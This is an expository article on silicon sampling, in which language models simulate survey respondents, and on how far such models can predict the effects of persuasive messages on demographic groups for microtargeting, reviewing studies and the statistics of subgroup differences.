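# Language models that predict how demographic groups react to messages, and their use in persuasion and microtargeting

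## What is being predicted, and why targeting needs the hardest part of it

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it can give a plausible reply when asked to answer a question as a retired farmer in Iowa or a young nurse in Detroit. In silicon sampling, a researcher describes hundreds or thousands of people to the model, has it answer the same question as each of them, and treats the answers as a survey sample of a population. Each simulated person is called a synthetic respondent.

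Social scientists and pollsters have tried the method on public opinion, companies on products, and campaigns on political messages. A model makes pretesting, the old practice of trying messages on a sample before paying to spread them, much cheaper. In microtargeting, a campaign sends different messages to different people based on data about them, and it may use the model to choose who gets which message.

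Three predictions are easy to confuse: what a group thinks, how far a message shifts opinion, and how much further it shifts one group's opinion than another's. Microtargeting depends on the third, which a model can predict badly even when it predicts the first well.

### How silicon sampling works

The researcher begins with a set of profiles, and these have to come from outside the model. The text that a model learned from over-represents some kinds of people, so a question put without any profile returns an answer from an unknown mixture. Drawing the profiles from a census or a good survey repairs the mixture. In symbols, the share of a population that gives answer *v* is

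$$P(v) = \sum_b P(v \mid b)\,P(b)$$

where *b* runs over the kinds of people. The census or survey supplies P(b), how common each kind is. The model supplies P(v | b), how that kind of person answers, and no amount of careful sampling corrects an error there.

Some researchers copy their profiles from individual survey records. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, instead built profiles using only the overall distribution of each of eight traits among American survey respondents, drawing a value for each trait separately. Separate draws lose the correlations between traits, so the sample contains more conservative Democrats, for instance, than the country does. The polling company Verasight, in its November 2026 test *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, took 1,000 profiles per state from a table of 21 million population cells.

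Next the researcher writes each profile out as a prompt. An example in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) describes a 39-year-old American man with a college education who puts himself at 87 on a scale from extremely liberal (0) to extremely conservative (100), owns a washing machine, a freezer and a personal computer, and thinks that 51% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. The researcher then adds the survey question, along with the text of the message if one is being tested, collects the answers, either as text or as the probabilities the model assigns to each option, and averages them by group.

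Testing a message means comparing responses to it with responses to no message or to some other text. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) describes how to simulate such a test, using a real experiment about free speech. Participants learned that the authorities had banned an Antifa protest. One version gave safety as the only reason, and the other added cancel culture. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that cancel culture is a big problem. To simulate this, the researcher puts a participant's age, gender, ideology, income and religion into the model's prompt, gets an answer under each version, repeats this with differently worded instructions, and averages the results.

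No human experiment can do quite the same, because a person who has read one version can't also be the person who hasn't. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) counts this among the method's biggest advantages and writes the effect on simulated person *i*, with traits *x*, as a plain subtraction:

$$\tau_i = g(t=1;\,x_i) - g(t=0;\,x_i)$$

Here *g* is the model's output and *t* marks whether the prompt contained the message. The subtraction removes chance differences between the people assigned to each condition, but the result can still be wrong because the difference between two predictions is itself a prediction. The essay *AI polls are fake polls* makes the same criticism of simulated opinion, arguing that silicon sampling only forecasts what a poll would find, whereas a real poll gathers new data.

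Two related methods differ from this one in their inputs or outputs. In a synthetic focus group, several synthetic respondents discuss a message or product in free text. The output is a conversation to read, with no control condition and nothing to average. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent that represents one real person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) contrasts the common approach, which puts a few background characteristics in the prompt, with digital twins, which use an archive of one person's earlier survey answers. Instead of using survey answers, Park and colleagues interviewed people for two hours each and gave the model the whole transcript (2024, summarised in the overview *AI-generated survey data*).

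### GPT-3 and the American voter

The method and its name come from political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023, Argyle, Busby and colleagues argued that a language model contains many biases, toward and against many groups, and that a description of a person selects among them. Most researchers had treated bias as a single fault of the whole system. The paper defines "algorithmic fidelity" as the degree to which the patterns inside a model mirror those in human groups.

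"Out of One, Many" tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, against the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. For each respondent in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves, the study gave GPT-3 a short first-person backstory based on up to ten survey answers, including race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and state of residence. It then measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name as the ending of a sentence about whom the speaker had voted for. The simulated vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% among the real respondents. For Donald Trump it was 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. Person by person, simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years. The 2020 figure matters most because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the election.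 The model matched independents poorly.

Two further studies tested GPT-3 on tasks other than predicting votes. In one, it listed four words to describe each party, as human respondents had done. Judges thought 61.2% of GPT-3's lists were written by people, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people had written. In the other, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. The associations between answers were close in strength to those in the human data.

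These results were striking for 2022, but the voting test was easy because the backstories included party and ideology, which together largely determine how an American votes. A later paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), tested 18 models on policy opinions and found weaknesses in subgroup analysis and severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Verasight found that its simulated voters got the direction of demographic divides right but made them too small. None of the three GPT-3 studies showed anyone a persuasive message. Argyle and colleagues warned that others could use models of such fidelity to target groups with misinformation and manipulation, but their evidence was about what people think and how they vote, not how they respond to persuasion.

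### Opinion, effect, and difference in effect

A small table of invented averages from statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows the quantities separately. The last column gives the result of the subtraction.

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 100 | 115 | 15 |
| Group b | 150 | 175 | 25 |

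The groups' opinions are the figures in the first column, 100 and 150. The treatment effect is how much the message changes the average answer, which is 15 in one group, 25 in the other, and 20 overall if the groups are of equal size. The subgroup difference in effect, which statisticians call an interaction, is 25 minus 15, or 10. If group b had started at 100 and ended at 125, the groups would have started with the same opinion, but the treatment effect and the subgroup difference would not change. So disagreement between old and young people about a policy is not evidence that they need different messages about it.

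A message's effect on a group is the group's opinion with the message minus its opinion without it. Comparing the effect across two groups takes a second subtraction, of one group's effect from the other's. If a model places a group 20 points too high both with and without the message, the errors cancel and it still gets the effect right. But a model whose opinion estimates are all within two points of the truth can get the sign of a one-point effect wrong, because its errors with and without the message may differ.

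Li and Ji tested language models on the first two kinds of prediction, a person's answer and the size of a message's effect. They used a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had seen one of eleven interventions or none, simulated every participant with three models, and scored the same simulated answers on both measures. The models predicted people's answers about as well as ordinary regressions fitted to the human data, with errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. In predicting effects, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by a little over 4. Across countries, accuracy about answers and accuracy about effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10.

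When Li and Ji added the real answers of six similar respondents to each prompt, the simulated individuals became more lifelike, but the error in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that walked the model through a psychological theory of environmental values reduced that error in eight of nine combinations, but a researcher choosing prompts by how lifelike the individuals were would not have picked it. Part of the problem was that simulated behaviour followed simulated belief too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and effort in a tree-planting task was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in one model's answers.

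All three models were small, cheap and well behind the current leaders, and the subject was always climate, so the errors may differ in size for other models and topics. Even so, showing that a simulation predicts people's opinions accurately does not show that it can predict how messages affect them.

A model's prediction may also reflect an observed association rather than the effect of a message. *Experimental and Observational Inferences from LLMs*, from a Brigham Young group, examines how a researcher can tell a causal estimate from an observational one in a model's output. For example, if people who hear a lot about crime tend to be more conservative, a model may predict more conservative views when a crime story appears in the prompt, whether or not the story would change anyone's views.

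The subgroup difference is even harder to estimate, including in experiments on real people. Gelman's post gives the arithmetic for an experiment on *N* people, half of whom see the message, with two groups of equal size. If individual answers have standard deviation σ, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 2σ/√N for the average effect. It is 4σ/√N for the subgroup difference, which combines four averages, each from a quarter of the sample. Gelman then assumes that the subgroup difference is half as large as the average effect, as in the table. Its ratio to its standard error is therefore a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, making the two ratios equal takes 16 times as many people.

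The factor of 16 depends on that assumption. With subgroup effects of 10 and 30 the factor is 4, and with effects of 0 and 40 it is 1. But under the default assumption, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the subgroup difference, and the differences that reach statistical significance are more than three times too large on average. A human experiment big enough to test a language model's predictions of average effects will therefore often be far too small to test its predictions about groups.

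### What targeting can gain

The alternative to targeting is to send everyone the best single message, the one with the largest average effect. Targeting is worth only what it adds to that. In words, the gain is the weighted average over groups of each group's best effect, minus the effect of the best single message. In symbols,

$$\text{gain} = \sum_g w_g \max_m \tau_{g,m} \;-\; \max_m \sum_g w_g\,\tau_{g,m}$$

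where $w_g$ is group *g*'s share of the population and $\tau_{g,m}$ is the effect of message *m* on that group. Both terms contain the same effects. The first picks the winner within each group and then averages; the second averages and then picks one winner for all.

Take two groups of equal size and two messages, with effects in percentage points:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
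| Message A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Better message in each group | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Sending everyone message A, the best single message, yields 3 points. Perfect targeting yields 3.5. The extra half point comes entirely from group 2, half the population, where B beats A by one point.

The formula doesn't include groups' opinions. Average effects alone don't produce a gain from targeting either, because if each message moved both groups equally, the same message would win in both and the formula's two terms would be identical. Subgroup differences are necessary but not sufficient. If message B's effects were 3 and 1, both messages would move group 1 two points more than group 2, but A would win in both groups and targeting would add nothing. (The difference might still help a campaign decide which group to spend a limited budget on.) Choosing a different message for each group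 helps only if the subgroup differences vary enough between messages that the winner changes from one group to the other.

Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, call this a crossover and illustrate it with two imaginary trials of text messages to customers. As customers' income rises, message B works less well and message A works slightly better, at the same rates in both trials. In the first trial, the messages average 24.5 and 26.5, and personalising by income raises the average to 26.9. In the second, they average 19.5 and 31.5, and personalising gains nothing because B works better for customers at practically every income.

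In their general model, the gain from targeting grows when people respond very differently to the same message. It shrinks when the people who respond well to one message also respond well to the others, or when the messages differ widely in average strength, because sending everyone the strongest one is then hard to beat. Such wide differences in strength seem common in politics. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) found in large online experiments that one campaign message may be many times as effective as another with the same purpose, while messages tailored to subgroups based on theory gave mixed results across issues.

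Shchetkina and Berman estimated the real gains from targeting using two megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions on one outcome. Both tested text reminders to get a flu shot. Choosing a reminder for each person improved on sending everyone the best single reminder by 4% in a trial with Walmart and by 18% in a trial at two health systems. The second trial had richer data on each person, including past flu vaccination, which accounts for much of the difference. In both trials, the algorithms learned from people's measured responses to every reminder, which is the information a campaign relying on a language model is trying to do without.

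A model that has to guess will sometimes guess wrong, and then targeting can do worse than no targeting. Return to the two groups, and suppose that the model picks the better message in each group with probability *p*. When it is right in both groups the average effect is 3.5. When it is wrong in both, group 1 gets B and group 2 gets A, for an average of 1.5. The expected yield is therefore

$$3.5p + 1.5(1-p) = 1.5 + 2p$$

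which exceeds the 3 points from message A only when *p* is above 0.75. A model that is right 70% of the time, well above chance, yields 2.9 points and leaves the campaign slightly worse off than if it had ignored the groups altogether.

The 0.75 threshold applies only to this example. Stronger crossovers lower it. If A moved the groups by 4 and 0 and B moved them by 0 and 4, targeting would help at any accuracy above 50%. The result also depends on which group the mistakes are in. In the original example, an error loses 3 points in group 1 but only 1 in group 2, so a model that is right 90% of the time in group 1 and 60% in group 2 yields 3.15 points, although its average accuracy is exactly 75%. Exaggerated predictions don't affect the choice of message if the exaggeration is uniform. The simulated framing effects in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey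 Simulation* (2026) kept much of the human pattern but were several times too large. Multiplying every number in the table by five would leave the same message best for each group, but it would badly mislead a campaign about whether the messages were worth paying for.

The calculation also assumes that the campaign knows which single message is best. If it picks one at random, it can expect 2.5 points, and targeting does better when *p* exceeds 0.5. In general, if the campaign picks message A with probability *q*, it can expect 2 + *q* points from the single message, and targeting does better when *p* exceeds 0.25 + *q*/2. If a pretest finds the better message nine times in ten, *p* must therefore exceed 0.70. Such a pretest has to measure only average effects, which usually takes a far smaller sample.

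## Predicting the results of 70 survey experiments

Much of the evidence that a language model can predict how messages move people comes from one project, by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer. They circulated a working paper in 2024 and published a revised version in *Nature* in July 2026 as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. OpenAI's GPT-4, the main model they tested, was good at telling strong effects from weak ones, but it predicted effects nearly twice their actual size. In the working paper, its predictions of which group a message would move more also had little relation to how people had reacted.

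### The archive and the simulation

The team first collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. The researchers who ran these 70 had preregistered them, recording their plans before seeing any data. Preregistration makes it harder to report only the comparisons that came out well. This matters because a model that always predicts success would look accurate if the archive contained mostly successes.

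The team then repeated each experiment using GPT-4 to simulate the answers of hypothetical Americans in each condition (a "silicon sample"), and compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

The archive changed between the two versions, so figures from one don't always apply to the other.

| | Working paper, 2024 | *Nature*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | 70 | 70 |
| Effects in them | 476 | 469 |
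| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| Megastudies | 9 | 15 |
| Effects in the megastudies | 346 | 606 |

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. A straight line relating the two therefore accounts for 72% of the variation (0.85 squared). The *Nature* version also describes the correlation as strong.

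A model could score this well by remembering results, since its training text includes many published experiments. The team therefore looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the working paper and remained high for such studies in *Nature*, so memory of the results can't explain the score. The 0.90 doesn't show that GPT-4 does better on studies it hasn't seen, because a correlation depends on the spread of the real effects as well as the size of the errors, and the unpublished studies have a different spread. GPT-4 may still have learned from older experiments that resembled the new ones. That doesn't undermine the result, because a campaign using the model would benefit from the same resemblance.

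The *Nature* version also reports high correlations for several prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. Having a permanent copy helps other researchers check the work, because a company can alter or retire a model like GPT-4 without notice.

The project also compared GPT-4 with human forecasters. The working paper reports that the model equalled or surpassed them. The *Nature* version makes a slightly weaker claim, that the model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Pooling averages many people's guesses, which cancels many individual mistakes, so pooled forecasts are harder to match than a typical person's. The economist Steve Bickley, in an account of the *Nature* version, notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. People and the model must therefore have made partly different mistakes.

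Correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower for the 606 megastudy effects in the *Nature* version than for the main archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. They could be lower even if the model's errors were no larger. The 70 experiments in the main archive cover many subjects and designs, so a forecaster can get a high correlation by recognising which designs have large effects. A megastudy compares interventions that all aim at the same outcome, and their effects are often closer together. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points in both settings. The correlation would be 0.93 if the real effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, but only 0.45 if they had a standard deviation of 1 point.

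Ben Tappin and colleagues ran a megastudy of political messages on real people for their 2023 microtargeting trial. A campaign choosing between ten versions of one appeal has a similar task, so the weaker result, for megastudies, is more relevant to it. A model that predicts as well as experts is still useful to a campaign that can't afford to hire them.

### Correcting effects that are too large

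Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every predicted effect would leave it unchanged. GPT-4 overestimated the effects by nearly that much. The working paper corrects its predictions by multiplying them by 0.56, so a predicted effect of 5 points becomes 2.8. That factor implies that the predictions were about 1.8 times the size of the real effects, and Bickley describes those in the *Nature* version as around twice the size.

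The difference matters when a campaign is deciding whether to send a message. If it can reach 100,000 people for $50,000, the predicted effect of 5 points would mean persuading 5,000 of them at $10 each. An effect of 2.8 points would mean persuading 2,800 at about $18 each, and the campaign might be able to persuade people for less by spending the money another way.

Multiplying the predictions by a constant cannot correct their order, and the constant has to come from experiments on people. Hewitt and colleagues estimated theirs, 0.56, for GPT-4 on American survey experiments. The public demonstration on their laboratory's website uses GPT-4o-mini to save money, and 0.56 may not be right for that model. Someone testing messages on another model, or in another country, would need a new constant.

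The *Nature* version also includes a survey of 460 social scientists on the probable uses and perceived risks of these predictions. The team used the archives to try out several uses, including pilot testing, choosing between interventions and identifying effects that need replication. It also tested risks, including that a model could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off a COVID vaccine.

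### Which group a message moves more

Simulated respondents have a gender, an ethnicity and a party, so their answers also give a predicted effect for each group, such as women or Republicans. GPT-4 predicted these effects well in both versions. Bickley reports that in the *Nature* version it did broadly well across groups, with some differences in accuracy in favour of white and Republican samples.

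This doesn't show that the model can help with targeting, which depends on how the effects differ between groups. In the working paper, Hewitt and colleagues correlated the predicted differences with the real ones. All figures here are from that version, which has 476 effects.

| Groups compared by | Correlation of predicted and real differences | The same, adjusted for sampling error | Real effects that differed between the groups |
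|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.01 | 0.17 | 6.3% |
| Ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.55 | 7.2% |
| Party | −0.03 | 0.41 | 15.4% |

The unadjusted correlations for gender and party are effectively zero. An invented example shows how this can happen with a model that is accurate within every group. The numbers are the effects of three messages, in points.

| | Women, real | Women, predicted | Men, real | Men, predicted | Women minus men, real | Women minus men, predicted |
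|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Message B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Message C | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | −1 | +1 |

Predicted and real effects correlate at 0.99 among women and 0.89 among men. The predicted and real differences between women and men correlate at −1, because the model gets the direction wrong every time. Effects vary by several points between messages but by only one point between the sexes, so a model that predicts roughly how strong each message is will score well in both groups, even if it can't predict how women and men differ. It will also choose the right message, C, for both.

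Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared 27 experiments with their replications, using 101,745 responses in all. They found that, with some exceptions, a treatment had much the same effect in every subgroup. This partly explained why experiments on different samples gave such similar results. If most kinds of people react alike, the mix of people in a sample makes little difference. A language model could therefore ignore the demographic profile in its prompt, answer as a generic American, and still predict the effect in each group quite well.

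The shares of real effects that differed between groups are as important as the correlations, because when groups react alike, there are no useful differences to predict and a campaign gains little from a better forecaster. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 5% of comparisons would show a difference by chance if no group ever differed from another. The shares for gender and ethnicity are barely above that, while the share for party is about three times as high, so party is the trait most likely to be worth predicting for.

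There may still be differences by gender and ethnicity. Gelman's arithmetic implies that an experiment big enough to detect an average effect will usually miss a smaller difference between groups, so the shares of 6.3% and 7.2% could leave out many real differences. Even a small difference can change which message is best for a group if two messages are nearly equally strong.

### What the adjustment for sampling error does

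The experiments' limited precision also affects the correlations, because the "real" differences in the archive are themselves estimates. Experiments in the working paper's archive have about 1,500 participants each. Suppose an experiment of that size has two conditions and two equal groups, and individual answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25. The standard error is then about 1.3 points for the average effect and 2.6 points for the difference in effect between the groups. If the true differences between groups are typically about 1 point, most of the measured difference is noise.

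Noise in the measurements lowers the correlation that even a perfect forecaster could achieve. When the errors are unrelated to the predictions,

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+E}}$$

where *V* is the variance of the true differences and *E* the variance of the measurement error. With standard deviations of 1 point for the true differences and 2.6 for the errors, the square root is 0.36. A model that knew every true difference exactly would correlate at only 0.36 with the measured ones. Dividing the measured correlation by the square root estimates how well the predictions match the true differences, which are what a campaign cares about.

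The working paper's adjustment must have done more than divide each correlation by a positive number, because the party correlation went from −0.03 to 0.41 and such division never changes a sign. A method that also gives more weight to the more precisely measured comparisons could produce that change. The ethnicity correlation kept its sign, and its rise from 0.16 to 0.55 is equivalent to dividing by 0.29. If the adjustment for ethnicity is read as division, a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.29 before adjustment, and GPT-4 scored a little over half of that.

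The adjusted figures are uncertain, though, because the 476 effects come from only 70 experiments, and effects from the same experiment share a subject and participants. If the effects amount to 70 independent observations, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.12. Dividing by 0.29 raises the standard error to about 0.4, roughly the size of the adjusted figure for party. GPT-4 may have picked up something real about how ethnic groups and parties react, but these figures don't establish it.

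The adjustment also improves only the score. The predictions stay as they were, and a campaign has to decide whether to use them. The obvious alternative is to assume that no message moves one group more than another. If predicted and real differences both average about zero, the predictions have a smaller mean squared error than that assumption only when

$$\sigma_p < 2\,r\,\sigma_d$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the predicted differences, $\sigma_d$ that of the true ones, and *r* the correlation between them. With the adjusted party correlation of 0.41, the predicted differences must be less than 0.82 times as spread out as the true ones. For gender the limit is 0.34 and for ethnicity 1.1. GPT-4 made average effects nearly twice too large. If it exaggerates subgroup differences by anything like as much, assuming no difference is the better forecast for all three traits,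 even if the adjusted correlations are right.

Exaggerated predictions can also lead a campaign to choose the wrong message when it combines simulated and measured effects. Suppose a pretest on real people finds message A one point better than B on average, and a model predicts a shift of 1.5 points towards B among the young. Together, these put B ahead by half a point among the young, so the campaign sends them B. Multiplying the shift by 0.56 reduces it to 0.84 points, which leaves A ahead. Even 0.56 is probably too high here, because Hewitt and colleagues fitted it to average effects, which GPT-4 predicts far better than differences between groups. The best multiplier shrinks as the correlation between predicted and measured effects weakens, and reaches zero when there is no correlation.

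### Lifelike answers and wrong effects

Many users of simulated respondents have no experimental results to compare with the predicted effects, so they check whether the simulated answers look like real people's. This check can mislead. Li and Ji's climate simulations matched people's answers fairly well but missed the interventions' effects.

This result is compatible with the high correlations in *Nature*. Li and Ji measured how many points separated a predicted effect from the real one, and a model that doubles every effect does badly on that measure even though its correlation stays the same. Their models were also smaller than GPT-4. Their errors were by far the largest for a form of environmental action that participants took, whereas the 70 experiments measured Americans' answers to survey questions.

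Rescaling would not remove some of those errors. Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions, each as a paraphrase, a version without its persuasive force and a version with that force reversed. GPT-4o-mini's predictions for attitudes generally moved in a sensible direction. Reversing a message about the scientific consensus on climate change lowered the predicted effect on belief by 4.5 points and on support for climate policy by 3.7. The predictions for action showed no pattern. Reversing the same message lowered the predicted effect by 1.3 points, but merely removing its persuasive force raised it by 3.5.

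Li and Ji told the model in the prompt that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes do, but this did not reliably improve its predictions. The error for action fell by 2.1 points for the consensus message but rose by 8.1 points for an exercise in which people imagine their future selves.

Including real answers from similar people in the prompt made individual answers the most lifelike, but it raised Claude 3 Haiku's error in the predicted effect on action from 8.4 points to 44.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's from 16.4 to 36.7. The prompt based on a psychological theory of environmental values reduced the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, which was still higher than that of the ordinary regressions. However, the regressions were fitted to human data, so a campaign that relies on simulation because it has no such data can't run them.

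Li and Ji's comparison of countries is more directly relevant to targeting, because a country is also a group. Only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini's answers were most lifelike and the ten where its predicted effects were most accurate. Chance alone would produce an overlap of one or two countries. Differences between countries accounted for about 1% of the variation in errors about answers, but 12% to 16% of the variation in errors about effects. A correction that works in one population may therefore be wrong in another. Two further climate experiments, with 5,948 people in 12 countries and 14,837 in 27, also showed no consistent link between lifelike answers and accurate effects.

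### Edited headlines and Republican readers

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested predictions of partisan reactions on a problem much like one a campaign faces. Feroz and Kunst used a language model to edit opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, to make conservatives more receptive to them. They then repeated the experiments with six OpenAI models, from o3-mini to GPT-5, simulating readers with the same demographic profiles as the human participants.

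In the first experiment, 179 Republicans read ten headlines that conservatives in a pilot study had trusted least. Each headline appeared either in its original form or with milder synonyms in place of its emotive words. The readers rated how trustworthy the headline was, whether it told the whole story and how willing they were to consider its point of view. The edits did not affect any of the three ratings, but they had robust effects among the simulated Republicans with all six models.

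Multiplying the predictions by a factor like 0.56 would also not have helped here, because they would still have shown an improvement. The models were wrong about whether this kind of edit works at all. One possible reason is that people skim headlines from a channel they distrust and don't notice the synonyms, while a model processes every word of its prompt.

The second experiment changed the framing of the headlines as well as the words, and this did work. Conservatives found the new versions more trustworthy and more complete and were more willing to engage with them, and liberals did not react against them. The simulations generally got the direction of the effects right but made some of them too large. They did worse on who would respond:

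- Three of the models, o3, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, predicted a backlash among liberals that did not happen.
- All six predicted that the edits would work better on people who identify strongly with their political group. Among the human participants, the strength of this identification made no detectable difference.

A publisher that believed the prediction of a backlash would show the new headlines to conservatives and keep the old ones for liberals. One version would have worked for both groups, so the prediction would have given the publisher a false reason to target them separately. The experiments covered only headlines from one channel and measured trust, not votes, but they show that models released well after GPT-4 can predict a party difference that does not exist.

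Feroz and Kunst also cite a larger test, in which Cui, Li and Zhou used three language models to replicate 156 psychology experiments. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. These interactions don't necessarily involve demographic groups.

### Fine-tuning and newer models

Developers can also train a model for the task. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built a dataset called SocSci210, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 openly available experiments. They then fine-tuned models on the individual responses, which means they continued the models' training on examples of this particular task. On whole studies that the models had never seen, the predictions of their strongest model, Socrates-Qwen-14B,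 were 36% more closely aligned with the distributions of human responses.

That is a clear gain in predicting answers. A closer match to the distribution of answers in each condition also makes accurate predictions of effects more likely, but doesn't guarantee them, for the reason Li and Ji give. If fine-tuning halves a model's error in the control condition and leaves its error in the message condition unchanged, the answers improve on average, but errors that used to cancel when one condition was subtracted from the other may no longer do so.

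The best evidence on recent models comes from asking them to forecast effects directly, without simulating respondents. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised experiments, and asked them to estimate each effect and a range around it. The models had no web access, and Vivalt scored each one only on papers released after its training data ended.

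On 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25, that would be 1.3 points. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' prediction ranges were also fairly accurate. They were meant to contain 80% of results, and for five of the six models they contained between 75% and 83%.

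The newer models overestimated effects much less than GPT-4 did. The line relating real effects to forecasts had a slope of 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A slope of 1 would mean that forecasts needed no rescaling, whereas GPT-4's predictions in the working paper had to be multiplied by 0.56. The change can't be attributed entirely to newer models, because the experiments were different, the plans were detailed, and the models forecast effects directly instead of answering as imaginary people. But on the same 21 papers, the older GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030, about 40% higher than GPT-6 Astra's, so some of the improvement seems to come from the models. The other four models were close to GPT-6 Astra, at about 0.023.

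Vivalt's results are less informative about targeting. Some of the questions were about how effects vary between people, but the main results score them together with all the others. Forecasts could score well overall and still be poor for subgroup differences, as GPT-4's were. It would be useful to compare forecasts of subgroup differences with always predicting zero, as Vivalt does for effects in general. Always predicting zero would be hard to beat, because most subgroup differences are zero or close to it.

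*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) ran a similar test on opinions. It had three leading models answer as groups defined by traits such as sex, age, education and income, and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. They understated or exaggerated differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely showed correctly which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so one model's answers can't reliably be used to check another's.

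These results concern opinions, and a model that gets a group's opinions wrong could in principle still predict how a message changes those opinions. But tests of newer models have so far shown no improvement in predicting which group a message affects more, and the simulated readers in Feroz and Kunst's experiments, including those simulated by GPT-5, got this wrong.

Some researchers prefer to use the predictions to reduce the number of people an experiment needs, rather than to replace people entirely. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) calls silicon sampling an unreliable substitute for people and studies ways to combine predictions with human responses. The simplest way is to predict each participant's answer from traits recorded before the experiment, then analyse the differences between the real and predicted answers. Random assignment keeps the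 estimated effect unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions remove some of the noise. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with people's answers, the experiment needs about a quarter fewer participants. An experiment that would have needed 16,000 people to measure a subgroup difference would still need 12,000.

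## Imitating public opinion: Pew's survey test and the 2026 Senate races

Polls have become expensive, partly because few people answer them. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) estimates that between 0.5% and 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Several survey companies now study or sell simulated respondents as an alternative, and Gallup announced in 2026 that it was researching them.

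In September, Pew Research Center found that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly. In November, the polling company Verasight reported that its simulated voters had predicted 14 Senate races less accurately than ordinary polls. Pew's simulation exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, while Verasight's understated them.

Both organisations have a stake in the result. Verasight sells surveys of real people and would lose business if a cheap simulation worked as well. Pew is a nonprofit, but its reputation rests on interviewing, and *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) commits it to reporting only what real people tell it. However, Verasight has published a full prompt from one of its simulations, and it finalised its Senate forecasts five weeks before Election Day. Academics with no polling business to protect have reached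 similar conclusions.

### Earlier warnings

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. Without a demographic profile in the prompt, the models' opinions were about as far from the public's as Democrats' are from Republicans' on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only slightly closer to that group's, and mostly the same groups remained the worst represented.

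In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee (2024) had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly a person feels towards each group. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, the survey that Argyle and colleagues had used to test GPT-3. But individual ratings varied much less than real people's do, and the statistical relationships between people's traits and their ratings were often wrong. Researchers need those relationships to estimate, for example, how much more warmly women feel towards a group than men do. The same prompt also gave different results over three months.

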